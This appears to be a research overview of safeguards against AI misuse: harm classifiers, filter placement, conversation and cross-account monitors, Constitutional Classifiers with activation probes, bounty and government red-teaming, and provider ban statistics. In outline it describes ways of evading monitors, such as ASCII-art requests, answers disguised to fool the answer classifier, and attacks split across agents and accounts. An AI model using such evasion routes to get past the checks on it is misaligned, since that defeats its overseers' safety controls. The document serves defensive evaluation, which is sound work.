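Claude Haiku 4.5 did far better on answers than on requests, possibly because it rated many of the questions acceptable to ask and only their answers harmful. But the answers were also unusually blatant, because the researchers had told the uncensored model to always respond in a very harmful way, even if that meant twisting the question. When a well-trained model does give a harmful answer, it is likely to be subtler, so the detection rates on answers are probably optimistic.

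The accuracy of general models also depends on how they are instructed. With a longer instruction, Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy on requests rose from 74.5% to 84.5%, while GPT-5.2's fell from 93.9% to as low as 86.1%. A company that writes a better instruction for its own model could therefore get quite different results.

Showing a model past cases can help even more than giving it a better instruction. In *External Experience Serving in Production LLM Systems*, Sun and Zhang (2026) tested Qwen3-8B on 1,500 examples from a live moderation service. The model had to pick the exact category from a scheme with up to three levels. It was right 46.7% of the time when it had only the list of categories, and 82.1% when software also looked up ten relevant past cases or rules for each request. Most of the improvement was in naming the precise kind of harm, since accuracy at the broadest level rose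 only from 79.8% to 89.8%. The lookup doubled the delay to 0.58 seconds and raised the false positive rate from 6.4% to 7.1%.

### What counts as harmful

Qwen3Guard labels some text "controversial" instead of safe or unsafe. Its user chooses whether to count that text as harmful (strict mode) or not (loose mode). In strict mode, the 8B version caught 94.9% of the 1,100 harmful requests. In loose mode it would have caught 82.3%, or about 139 fewer. If both sizes of Qwen3Guard in the test had run in loose mode, the 8B version would have fallen from first place to sixteenth.

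Strict mode flagged none of the 300 harmless prompts because Waibl and colleagues left out borderline requests, which a strict policy is most likely to block by mistake. They expect such requests to raise false positive rates for both specialised and general systems, but they did not measure this.

Some of the misses also reflect differences in policy. Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety rates text for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. In the request test it caught 90% of hate speech and 93% of sexual content, but only 7% of hacking requests and 13% of privacy violations. Its overall score of 52.9%, from a single run, is a poor measure of how well it does the job Microsoft designed it for. Some of the test's labels are also debatable. One request labelled harmful is for advice on how to avoid being recognised at a group sex event, which many providers' policies would not obviously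 forbid.

### Disguised requests

General models did better than dedicated detectors when the researchers disguised the requests as jailbreaks. They compared 14 general models with five detectors built to spot jailbreaks or prompt injection (hiding instructions in text to take control of a model). GPT-5.2 caught 90.5% of the harmful jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 15.9% of harmless requests in the same disguises. Lakera Guard caught 95.3% but wrongly flagged 81.9%. The median false positive rate was 50.4% for the dedicated detectors and 14.2% for the general models.

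Part of this gap arises because the researchers labelled harmless questions inside jailbreaks as harmless, while the detectors mostly react to the jailbreak itself. A provider that forbids unauthorised jailbreaks, as Anthropic does, might want to know about such attempts whatever the question was.

The order reversed again on prompt injection. The detector PIGuard caught 92.1% of injections with a false positive rate of 0.3%, while no general model caught more than 69.2%. However, the researchers had asked the general models whether the text was harmful, and many injected instructions do little harm by themselves.

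### Checking requests, answers or both

A classifier's accuracy does not settle where to put it. Hu, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing Where and How to Moderate*, compared filters on requests only, on answers only and on both. The researchers, from Microsoft and the AI company Goodfire, used two measures of what finally reaches the user:

- **Usefulness** is the share of all requests that end with the user seeing a harmless, relevant answer.
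- **Harmful exposure** is the share of all requests that end with the user seeing a harmful answer.

The product test used 1,250 English requests, which annotators wrote to cover Azure's four categories. GPT-4 or GPT-5.1 answered them, Azure's service did the filtering, and people labelled the results. In a second test, GPT-5 answered 5,654 requests from ToxicChat, a public dataset, a different filter was used, and language models graded the results. Every figure in the table is a share of all requests.

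| Filter | Product: usefulness | Product: harmful exposure | Product: harmless requests blocked | ToxicChat: usefulness | ToxicChat: harmful exposure | ToxicChat: harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.0% | 3.68% | 0% | 95.8% | 1.33% | 0% |
| Requests only | 47.8% | 1.28% | 3.28% | 84.3% | 0.28% | 1.95% |
| Answers only | 85.7% | 2.40% | 2.08% | 92.6% | 0.62% | 1.43% |
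| Both | 45.8% | 0.96% | 5.20% | 83.2% | 0.19% | 3.01% |
| Answers only, with rewriting | 95.0% | 2.40% | 0% | 96.0% | 0.62% | 0.27% |

Filtering only the answers was the most useful way to block because the models already handled most harmful requests safely. A request filter stops those conversations before the model can refuse or redirect, whereas an answer filter needs to block only the unsafe answers.

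The size of the advantage depends a lot on how usefulness is defined. A refusal by the model counts as useful if it gives a reason and relates to the request, but a standard block message never counts as useful. In the product test, the request filter blocked about half of all requests, and more than nine in ten of those were harmful. Most of the 38-point gap therefore comes from people who asked for something harmful and got a block message instead of a considerate refusal. The difference can matter a great deal to someone asking about suicide, but much less to someone writing hate speech. For people with harmless requests, the gap was only 1.2 points.

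Checking both requests and answers let the fewest harmful answers through because each had to get past two filters. With no filter, users would have seen 46 harmful answers in the product test. The answer filter alone let through 30, the request filter alone 16, and the two together 12. The request filter may have done better than the answer filter because both tests used filters designed mainly for short text that resembles a request. A filter made for answers might change the result, and so might a few different cases, since the counts are small.

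Hu and colleagues suggest that a company first decide how much harmful exposure it will accept, then choose the most useful option within that limit. On the product data, the best choice is to check only answers if the limit is 2.4% or more, only requests if it is between 1.28% and 2.4%, and both if it is between 0.96% and 1.28%. None of these filters can meet a limit below 0.96%.

The differences are much smaller in real traffic. The researchers replayed 150,454 requests from two days of use, labelling them automatically because privacy rules prevented anyone from reading them. Switching from both filters to the answer filter alone reduced the number of harmless requests blocked from about 178 to 140, and users would have seen about two more harmful answers. Even then, about four in five blocks stopped a harmless request, which is expected when misuse is rare.

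Answer filters are difficult to use with streamed answers. They can also act too late when the model is an agent, because it may have deleted a file or sent an email before anything checks its final answer.

### Rewriting blocked answers

A service can replace a flagged answer instead of blocking it. In the version that Hu and colleagues selected, small classifiers first decide whether the request should get a refusal or a safer answer, and identify the request's subject. Qwen3-4B, a small language model, then writes the replacement. The original filter checks the replacement once, and the service blocks it if the filter flags it.

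In the product test, rewriting saved 117 of 120 flagged answers, and human reviewers judged all 117 safe and relevant. Usefulness rose from 85.7% to 95.0%, slightly higher than with no filter. Harmful exposure stayed the same because rewriting did not affect the 30 harmful answers that the filter missed. The extra step took about half a second on average, compared with almost 14 seconds when large language models made the initial decisions.

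Many of the saved answers were still refusals. Of 109 rewrites the researchers examined closely, 72 were refusals, shortened from an average of 326 words to 61. The other 37 kept the harmless part of the request but used more general language and were about a third shorter. Some rewrites on subjects close to self-harm left out crisis helplines that were in the original answers. The usefulness score did not reflect this, since an answer without a helpline can still be harmless and relevant.

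Rewriting also means that a user who chose GPT-5.1 would receive text from a much smaller model. Unlike a user who sees a block message, they would not know that a filter was involved unless the service told them.

### Whole conversations and several accounts

BELLS-O and the filter-placement study evaluate one request or exchange at a time. A user can spread a harmful project over several messages that each look acceptable. Reading the earlier messages can also show that a user is innocent, because a strange question may make sense in context.

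*Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) tested one detector on the same conversations with and without the user's earlier messages. When the detector read only the latest message, it missed 6.3% of harmful conversations and wrongly flagged 51.2% of harmless ones. When it read all of the user's messages so far, it missed 4.2% and wrongly flagged 22.0%. Including the earlier messages mainly reduced false alarms, though 22% is still far too high for a public service. It made no difference to a second classifier, which flagged every conversation either way.

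Harm can also become visible too late. In *PsychoPass* (2026), Llama Guard 4 caught 24% of six-turn adversarial conversations, and only 16% when the researchers removed the last turn.

In *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026) found that a program could get a perfect score on one existing dataset of conversations by counting messages, because every harmful conversation had three user messages and every harmless one had a single message. They built a new test in which harmful and harmless conversations had the same length and topics. Three existing systems that read the full transcripts separated the two almost perfectly, but software had generated these conversations. On attacks written by people, Llama Guard 3 ranked a random harmful conversation above a random harmless one only 69.5% of the time, while Qwen3Guard still did so 99.7% of the time.

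Checking the whole conversation for every new message takes a lot of computation, since the text grows with each turn. In *Defensive M2S*, Kim (2026) reduced this computation by training classifiers on conversations compressed into a single short message. The best version caught 93.8% of attacks while processing 94.6% less text.

Even a complete transcript is not enough to reveal an attack if someone splits the work among several accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that groups similar conversations from different accounts. When a group looks suspicious enough, a language model reads its most suspicious conversations together and decides whether they belong to one attack. To test the monitor, the researchers had a coordinating model divide hacking tasks into pieces that looked like ordinary programming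 and give them to separate agents.

With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, the new monitor caught 65.8% of the attacks, while a standard monitor that saw one conversation at a time caught 55%. Both wrongly refused something in about 1.5% of harmless conversations. When set to catch 85% of attacks, the new monitor disrupted 4.3% of harmless conversations and the standard one disrupted 9%. About 99% of traffic had almost no extra delay.

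Pooling evidence makes it harder to avoid detection by using several accounts. But its advantage shrank as the researchers added harmless traffic, and harmful conversations are likely to be much rarer than one in a hundred on a real service. Pooling also requires the provider to compare conversations from different customers, which may be impossible when customers do not let it keep their data.

### Rare misuse, other languages and determined attackers

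Test sets contain a much higher share of harmful content than real traffic, and usually too few harmless examples to measure small error rates. According to Waibl and colleagues, a classifier that flags none of 300 harmless prompts could still wrongly flag up to 1.3% of harmless prompts overall, or 13,000 in a million. The example at the start of the previous section assumed a rate of 0.05%, or 500 in a million. Researchers would need to test several thousand harmless prompts to tell these two rates apart.

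Evidence is also scarce for most of the world's languages. The ordinary request and answer tests in BELLS-O are almost entirely in English, but its jailbreak test includes machine translations into languages for which models have little training data, such as Zulu. The median general model caught 80.2% of these harmful requests, while the median dedicated detector caught 16.6%. The general models ranged from 39.1% for Ministral 14B to 89.3% for GPT-5 nano. Qwen3Guard and most other specialised classifiers were not run on this test, so their high scores in English may not hold in other languages.

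Finally, the prompts in these datasets are fixed, whereas a real attacker would reword a prompt that a classifier had caught. An attacker could start by drawing the request as ASCII art, with large letters made out of smaller characters. When Waibl and colleagues tried this, 17 of 19 systems caught fewer than half of the harmful requests. The researchers did not check whether the protected model could read the drawings well enough to answer.

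## How classifiers hold up against expert attackers

Providers also test classifiers by paying people to break them. The most detailed public results concern Constitutional Classifiers, which Anthropic built to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In these tests the attackers look for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works across many questions. A trick that works once is of limited use to a novice who wants to build a weapon, because the novice needs many correct answers and can't tell which ones are wrong.

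### The first Constitutional Classifiers

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, placed one classifier on requests and another on answers, and trained both on artificial examples. They began with a "constitution", a list of rules in plain language that names forbidden subjects, such as purifying restricted chemicals, and permitted ones, such as high-school chemistry. A model with no safety training then wrote requests and answers for each category. Software translated and paraphrased these examples and rewrote some in the style of known jailbreaks. If a new danger appears, the team can change the rules and generate new data without waiting for real cases.

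The answer classifier works on streamed text. After every token, it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the service cuts off the answer when the estimate passes a threshold.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and 183 of them made a serious attempt. They could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got answers to ten forbidden questions. Over an estimated 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417), nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail that an unprotected model gives. The most successful participant got fully detailed answers to six questions across all their reports. One report seemed to succeed completely, but this was due to a bug that let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had raised a flag, which a real attacker could also have used.

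The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website, which made it unusable as a product. Sharma and colleagues therefore built a second version, covering only chemical weapons, with smaller classifiers, more rules about harmless content and new thresholds. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a blog post on the same work, reports a test with 10,000 generated jailbreak prompts, in which the classifiers cut the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. The second version needed 23.7% more computing power than the model alone. In a sample of 5,000 live conversations, it raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations, which was too few to be statistically significant.

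Human attackers therefore spent their thousands of hours on a different version from the one with the low refusal rate. Refusals also depend on how much the rules cover. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the prototype's broader rules, it refused about 1.74% of live traffic.

In February 2025, Anthropic opened a week-long public demonstration in which people could try to jailbreak a chemical weapons version. The 339 people who got past at least one of the eight questions spent about 3,700 hours on it in total. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, and Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks to be universal.

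The demonstration was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader immediately told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a weapon builder would have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In normal operation, it could have used the first five days of flagged attempts to investigate the accounts and fix the weaknesses, so holding out for five days has some value even if someone eventually breaks the defence.

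### Judging the answer together with the request

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addresses two general weaknesses that further testing found in the two-classifier design. Some attacks hid the request from the first classifier. Others got the model to disguise its answer so that it looked harmless to the second classifier, which checked the answer without the request.

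Such disguises make the model less capable, so a weapon builder would get worse help than the model normally gives. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4's score fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49.0% under another. The gap between the two lower scores worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that weaken the model less.

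The researchers replaced both classifiers with one exchange classifier. It first scores the request alone, then scores the answer as it is generated, using the request as context. They used their existing request classifier for this without special training. The change raised the cost of the safeguard by 50% because a larger model now had to process the answers.

### The cost of a cascade

Cunningham and colleagues built a cascade to reduce computation, with a smaller classifier in front of a better one. The first stage can raise many false alarms without annoying users because its flags don't block anything.

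Suppose that the second stage costs 1 unit per exchange. The first stage costs about a third as much and passes on about 10% of traffic, so the average cost per exchange is:

1/3 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.433

The first stage uses less compute per input than the second, but it accounts for 77% of the total (0.333 / 0.433) because it processes all the traffic. Halving the traffic passed to the second stage would therefore save only about 12%, while halving the first stage's compute would save 38%. Together with a newer base model and faster software, the cascade reduced the safeguard's compute by a factor of 5.4 compared with the single exchange classifier. The first stage used most of the remaining compute, and the researchers then replaced it with a probe.

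### How the probe works

As a language model processes each token, it computes a long list of numbers, its activations, which the service normally discards. The probe multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight and adds up the results. If a(t) stands for the activations at token t, the raw score is:

z(t) = w · a(t) + b

The weights w and the constant b come from training. A standard function, σ, turns the score into a probability, so a score of 0 becomes 50%, a score of 3 about 95% and a score of −4 about 2%. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a medium-sized open model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

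A single odd token can produce a high score, so during training the researchers average the score over the last 16 tokens:

s(t) = [z(t) + z(t − 1) + … + z(t − 15)] / 16

In live use they replace this with a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because the software then has to store only one number.

Training is hard because each example has one label for the whole exchange, while the probe has to score every token. Two answers might open with the same harmless paragraph, but only one then turns harmful. Ordinary training labels every token of that answer harmful and every token of the other harmless, which pushes the probe towards 50% on the harmless paragraph they share. A probe that learned to do this would raise false alarms on many innocent answers.

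The researchers avoid this by weighting the tokens unequally. The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is:

loss = Σ v(t) × L(y, σ(s(t)))

v(t) = exp(s(t)/τ) / Σ exp(s(u)/τ)

Here y is the label (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless), and L is the usual penalty for a wrong prediction, which grows as the probe becomes more confident in the wrong answer. The second sum runs over all positions u in the exchange. The constant τ, which the researchers set to 1, controls how unequal the weights are. Tokens with high scores get large weights, and tokens the probe rates harmless get almost none.

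In a harmful exchange, a probe might correctly score 300 harmless tokens at −4 and the 100 harmful tokens that follow at 3. With equal weights, the loss would be 3.03, and more than 99% of it would come from the harmless opening. The formula above gives the opening only 0.3% of the weight, which reduces the loss to 0.06. In a harmless exchange, the same weighting increases the loss if the probe wrongly gives one passage a high score, because that passage gets nearly all the weight. This suits streaming, where one false alarm is enough to stop an answer.

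The probe missed roughly 1.4% of attacks in about 7,000 stored exchanges from earlier red-teaming. It did better than the smaller separate classifier and almost as well as the larger one, though it flagged harmless scientific requests more often. The two separate classifiers made mistakes that were more similar to each other's than to the probe's. Karne had found that text monitors tend to miss the same requests, so a monitor that reads something other than text may partly solve the problem.

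The final system uses this difference. The probe scores every exchange, and when its score is high enough, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 scores the exchange too. The system then combines the two:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

If the probe gives 2 (88% likely to be harmful) and the classifier gives −4 (2%), the combined score is −0.7, or about 33%. If the classifier gives −1 instead, the combined score is 0.65, or 66%. The probe still gets 55% of the weight after the classifier, which takes more compute, has run on the exchange. In their tests on stored attacks, the researchers chose the best weight for each pair of classifiers on the same data they used to measure the result, so that result is a little optimistic. But an equal split did almost as well, so the exact weights probably matter little.

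### Four systems under attack

Cunningham and colleagues paid people to attack all four designs. Participants received access to the protected model and eight forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Language models graded the answers against lists of details taken from an unprotected model's answers. The researchers counted a "high-risk vulnerability" whenever a single attack produced answers to more than five of the eight questions that each scored at least half as high as the unprotected model's. The top reward was between $25,000 and $35,000, depending on the round.

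The intervals in the table are rough 95% confidence intervals. They assume that serious failures occur at random and at a constant rate.

| System | Serious failures | Attempts | Failures per million attempts | 95% interval | Relative computing cost | Production refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10.0–32.0 | 100 | 0.073% |
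| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1.1–32.0 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 2.9–20.5 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier (final system) | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1–28.1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The drop in cost is certain, but the order of robustness is much less so. The final system had one serious failure in 198,000 attempts, while the oldest system's failure rate would have produced about four. If the two were equally robust, the final system would still do at least this well by chance about 15% of the time. The evidence is stronger for exchange classifiers as a group. The three systems that use them had 8 serious failures in 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older design. If the two designs were equally robust, a difference at least this large in favour of exchange classifiers would occur by chance between 4% and 5% of the time. The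 counts are too small to rank the three newer systems against each other.

Even these calculations are generous, because attempts are not independent. One skilled person may send thousands of messages while developing a single attack. Anthropic also changed the rules for the last two systems. It replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants practice questions with the grading lists, and raised the reward for universal jailbreaks. These changes should have made serious attacks easier to find. But Anthropic also paid less for attacks that answered only some of the questions, so participants had less reason to report an attack that worked on six of the eight.

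The time needed to find a jailbreak is another measure of difficulty. Participants found four jailbreaks that got the oldest system to answer all eight questions at half detail, after an average of 27 hours each. They found one for the exchange classifier, after 100 hours, and none for the final system in 1,736 hours of attacks. At 95% confidence, the rate for the final system could still be as high as about one universal jailbreak per 580 hours of similar effort, which is about three weeks of full-time work for five people.

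No participant in the bounty programme found a jailbreak that made the two-stage cascade answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unprotected model. But a footnote in the paper says that experts working outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. The abstract in the conference listing of *Constitutional Classifiers++* presents this same cascade as the production-grade system and cites its record in more than 560,000 attempts. The record was accurate, but it applied only to attackers like those in the bounty. Cunningham and colleagues report only bounty results for the final system, so how it would fare against the experts is unknown.

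In the tests, serious failures were rare and took skilled people tens of hours to find. That difficulty is enough to deter casual misusers, and it gives the provider time to notice repeated attempts. But finding only one failure does not prove that a well-funded group could not get through.

### A month of live traffic

Between 1 December 2025 and 1 January 2026, Anthropic ran the final system in a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, where it scored live traffic without controlling what users received. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic on for a second check, and the full system flagged 0.05%.

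Most of the saving in compute comes from the escalation rate. The probe uses almost no compute, so the average exchange uses about 0.055 units, compared with 0.433 for the earlier cascade, which is the eightfold reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report. Anthropic estimates that the system adds roughly 1% in compute when protecting Claude Opus 4, whereas the 2025 version added 23.7%.

The 0.05% is the share of all production requests that the system refused, so the share of harmful requests it missed remains unknown. Anthropic's blog post describes the figure as the refusal rate on harmless queries, and the two rates are nearly equal if misuse is rare. If 10 requests in a million were harmful, as in the earlier example, at least 490 of the 500 flags would be wrong. The wrong flags would also be spread unevenly across subjects, since Sharma and colleagues had found earlier that their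 classifiers blocked more harmless requests when the subject was chemistry.

Anthropic's publications give two refusal rates for the older system, 0.38% and 0.073%, which come from different tests of different versions. The first is the increase in refusals that Sharma and colleagues found in their 5,000 conversations. The second is the share of requests refused by a later rebuild of the two-classifier design in its first week on live traffic. The rebuild used different classifiers and covered more kinds of weapon, but Anthropic set its thresholds to refuse only 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. The 2025 team had accepted an increase of up to 0.5% on the longer conversations in that collection. Sampling error may also explain part of the gap, since a rate of 0.073% would mean only about four refusals in 5,000.

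Anthropic's claim that refusals fell by 87% is based on the drop from 0.38% in the old system to 0.05% in the new one. The drop was about a third relative to the rebuild, which is the closer comparison. The final system refused slightly more than either of the two intermediate designs, so its main advantage over them is that it costs less to run.

### OpenAI's two-tier monitor

OpenAI also uses a cascade, but its first stage screens by subject, using a fast classifier to detect conversations about biology and chemistry or about cybersecurity. A second model, similar to gpt-oss-safeguard, then reasons about where the text belongs in a written list of threats and blocks answers it rates as high risk. An attacker has to hide what the conversation is about, which may be harder than hiding its purpose, but harmless biology homework also goes to the slower second stage.

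With GPT-5.6, OpenAI added activation classifiers, its name for probes, to the family's two more capable models. When a classifier detects signs that a harmful answer is coming, the service pauses the stream while a separate check determines whether to continue. Activations differ between models, so OpenAI has to train new classifiers for each model.

On a test set of deliberately difficult cases, the whole monitor caught 94.8% of high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of cybersecurity cases. OpenAI gives no false positive rates with these figures, but it concedes that the new safeguards disrupt harmless work. It says the safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in the family, block roughly ten times more potentially harmful cyber activity than earlier safeguards. The increase could come from better detection, a stricter policy or both.

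OpenAI relied heavily on automated attackers to test this system, using more than 700,000 GPU-hours to search for universal jailbreaks. With blocking turned off, the model solved 83.0% of a set of hacking tasks under the best attack, compared with 83.6% without it. The jailbreak therefore hardly weakened the model, unlike the two that Anthropic had measured on Opus 4. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded on 10.0% of tasks at first and on none after OpenAI made repairs, though that last result covers only this one attack.

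Human experts fared better at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. They found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks in every round of testing before the launch of GPT-5.6 Sol, often within hours, and the jailbreaks seemed to leave the model's hacking skills intact. Unlike ordinary attackers, the testers could read the monitor's reasoning, the exact wording of the policy and the classifiers' verdicts as they worked. OpenAI worked to fix the specific vulnerabilities they reported, but AISI expected more testing to find similar ones.

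### What Astra's refusal rate measures

For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI put more effort into the model's own refusals. Its 91.5% refusal rate on cybersecurity jailbreaks comes from a test of the model without any of the monitors around it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the results for the other subjects as well:

| Type of jailbreak | GPT-5.6 Sol refused | GPT-6 Astra refused |
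|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6% | 94.7% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 59.0% | 91.5% |

The difference is too large to be due to chance. For cybersecurity, the 95% intervals are 88.4% to 94.4% for Astra and 53.9% to 64.1% for Sol. But OpenAI had told its attacking models to write prompts that broke earlier GPT models, so the older model was bound to do badly, and its 5.8% doesn't show how it handles ordinary requests. The comparison would be fairer if equally skilled attackers had spent the same time on each model.

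OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacking model that had played no part in Astra's training, which makes it less likely that Astra had only learned to recognise the attacks of the model it trained against. OpenAI also ran a separate test with attackers that read each reply and adapted over several turns. A model passes this test only if it withstands every attempt within the attacker's budget. Astra again did better than earlier models.

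SecureBio, an outside biosecurity organisation, tested Astra with its safeguards on. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused more of the harmless requests, 4.7% compared with 1% for Sol. The requests came from a test set, so these percentages don't describe live traffic.

### Rating how serious a jailbreak is

Jailbreak counts don't separate minor lapses from dangerous ones unless testers agree on what to count. Anthropic's bounty used a cut-off of more than five questions out of eight. OpenAI's outside testers on Astra first checked whether an attack got the model to do things the policy forbids, then measured how much of its skill the model kept. The two companies' results are therefore hard to compare.

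In 2026 Anthropic proposed a draft scale for jailbreaks in cybersecurity, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Four scores determine the level:

| Score | What raises it |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak takes attackers further beyond the tools they already have |
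| Breadth | The same technique works on more kinds of target or task |
| Ease of weaponization | Turning the technique into a working attack takes less effort and skill |
| Discoverability | The technique is public or easy to find |

The sum of the scores sets a minimum level, which reviewers may raise, for instance when no repair is likely soon. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 whatever the other scores would have been.

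Because capability gain depends on what other tools are available, a jailbreak's level can change while the model's behaviour stays the same. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw then would rate as severe, assuming no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would rate zero today, because every security scanner detects the flaw. The level is a sensible measure of present danger but a less useful measure of whether the model follows its rules, since a safeguard can fail completely and still produce a CJS-0.

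Discoverability is similarly difficult to rate because it can change. A technique that a trusted tester reports in confidence scores zero for discoverability, but the score rises sharply if the technique leaks, so a provider would have to review old ratings. The scale is also still one company's draft, though Anthropic is developing it with partners. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it was working with others in the industry on a common rating system.

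### Results from outside testers

Outside testers have kept finding ways through, but the best-defended models take them longer to break. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on AISI's work, Davies reported that the institute had broken every system it tested, but that for some models the time needed rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. A model's capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance, and Davies concluded that the gains came from engineering work on safeguards. According to UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025), AISI's December 2025 report on AI trends also found every system vulnerable, with protection varying between companies.

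The pattern continued in 2026, when the institute's experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. It worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied, and also worked when the model was acting as an agent over many turns. The results for GPT-5.6 Sol, which came next, are described above. On Astra, four private red-teaming companies found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, although they could see which safeguard had blocked each attempt. OpenAI's automated search did find new techniques that got the model to help develop exploits, and the company then made changes to counter them.

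The clearest comparison between companies is *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (29 July 2026), from the safety research organisation FAR.AI. It estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four leading models reliably for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for less than $300.

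GPT-5.6 Sol withstood attacks from one outside team, but another broke its safeguards within hours. The institute probably succeeded in part because it had privileged information about the safeguards, and its testers may also have been more skilled or more persistent. A report that safeguards held therefore needs to state who attacked them, for how long and with what information. Such a result also doesn't show how often ordinary users have harmless requests blocked, which matters for Fable 5 because Anthropic had widened the range of harmless requests that its classifiers block.

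An attacker who gives up on Fable 5 can try a model that costs less than $300 to break. The protection that stronger classifiers add therefore depends on what Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol can do that the easily broken models cannot.

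## What providers' enforcement figures show

Tests with paid attackers measure how hard a safeguard is to break, but the main public evidence on how often providers ban customers, and how often those bans are mistakes, is what providers report about themselves. On its Transparency Hub, a web page launched in February 2025, Anthropic publishes half-yearly totals of the accounts it banned, the appeals it received and the bans it reversed on appeal (Anthropic, 2025). The last two columns of the table are ratios of these totals.

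| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Appeals per 100 bans | Reversals per 100 appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6 |

Anthropic banned some 63,000 accounts a day in the first half of 2026, about eight times as many as in the previous six months. Appeals grew almost as fast, but the number of bans reversed on appeal grew about 25-fold, to 42,000. If appeals had succeeded at the same rate as in late 2025, about 13,000 bans would have been reversed.

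### Why the reversal rate is not an error rate

In early 2026, Anthropic reversed bans in 11% of appeals, but it received only one appeal for every 29 bans, so the 11% is not the share of all bans that were mistakes. If every reversal corrected a mistake, at least 42,000 of the 11.4 million bans were wrong, or 0.37%. If the bans that nobody appealed were wrong as often as the appealed ones, there were about 1.2 million mistakes. The true number is probably between these figures, because people who did nothing wrong have more reason to appeal, though some will not bother and reviewers may wrongly reject the appeals of others.

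The false positive rate is the share of harmless accounts that are banned, so even an exact count of mistaken bans would not be enough to calculate it. A hundred thousand mistaken bans would be 1% of 10 million harmless accounts but 0.1% of 100 million, and Anthropic does not publish the number of accounts alongside the bans. The detection rate is also unknown, because nobody knows how many misusers kept their accounts.

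Many bans may also have nothing to do with what a user asked Claude. In its help pages, Anthropic lists three grounds for a ban: repeated violations of the Usage Policy, opening an account from an unsupported location, and breaches of the terms of service. The current Usage Policy forbids automated sign-ups and returning under a new account after a ban, so one person using a script to open accounts could receive thousands of bans.

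If, for example, 10 million of the 11.4 million banned accounts were automated sign-ups whose operators never appealed, all 398,000 appeals would have come from the other 1.4 million accounts, or 28 for every 100 bans. Anthropic would then have reversed 3% of those bans, compared with 0.37% of all bans. Anthropic does not break the total down by reason for the ban, so outsiders can't tell whether this example is realistic.

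The total also combines bans at sign-up with bans for something the user did with Claude, so readers can't tell from it which kind prevents more harm.

Anthropic has also changed how it describes the bans. For late 2024, Anthropic (2025) mentioned only violations of the Usage Policy. For late 2025, Anthropic (2026) also mentioned violations of its terms of service and its policy on supported regions. It may have described the same practice more fully, but if it began to count more kinds of ban, the first two rows of the table are not comparable with the last two.

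### The jump in 2026

Anthropic (2026) did not explain the increase to 11.4 million. The change in wording can't be the reason, because Anthropic described the grounds the same way for late 2025 and early 2026. Having more users could raise all three totals, but it would not by itself make appeals more likely to succeed.

A wave of automated sign-ups may explain the figures better, but not fully. If all the additional bans had fallen on automated accounts that never appeal, the number of appeals would have stayed near 52,000. Either the additional bans affected many real people, or the operators of automated accounts also appealed in large numbers.

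Anthropic's reports on serious misuse do not explain the total either. Anthropic (2026) describes cases it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, such as cyberattacks, scams and surveillance, but it chose the most notable and novel cases and warns that they are not typical.

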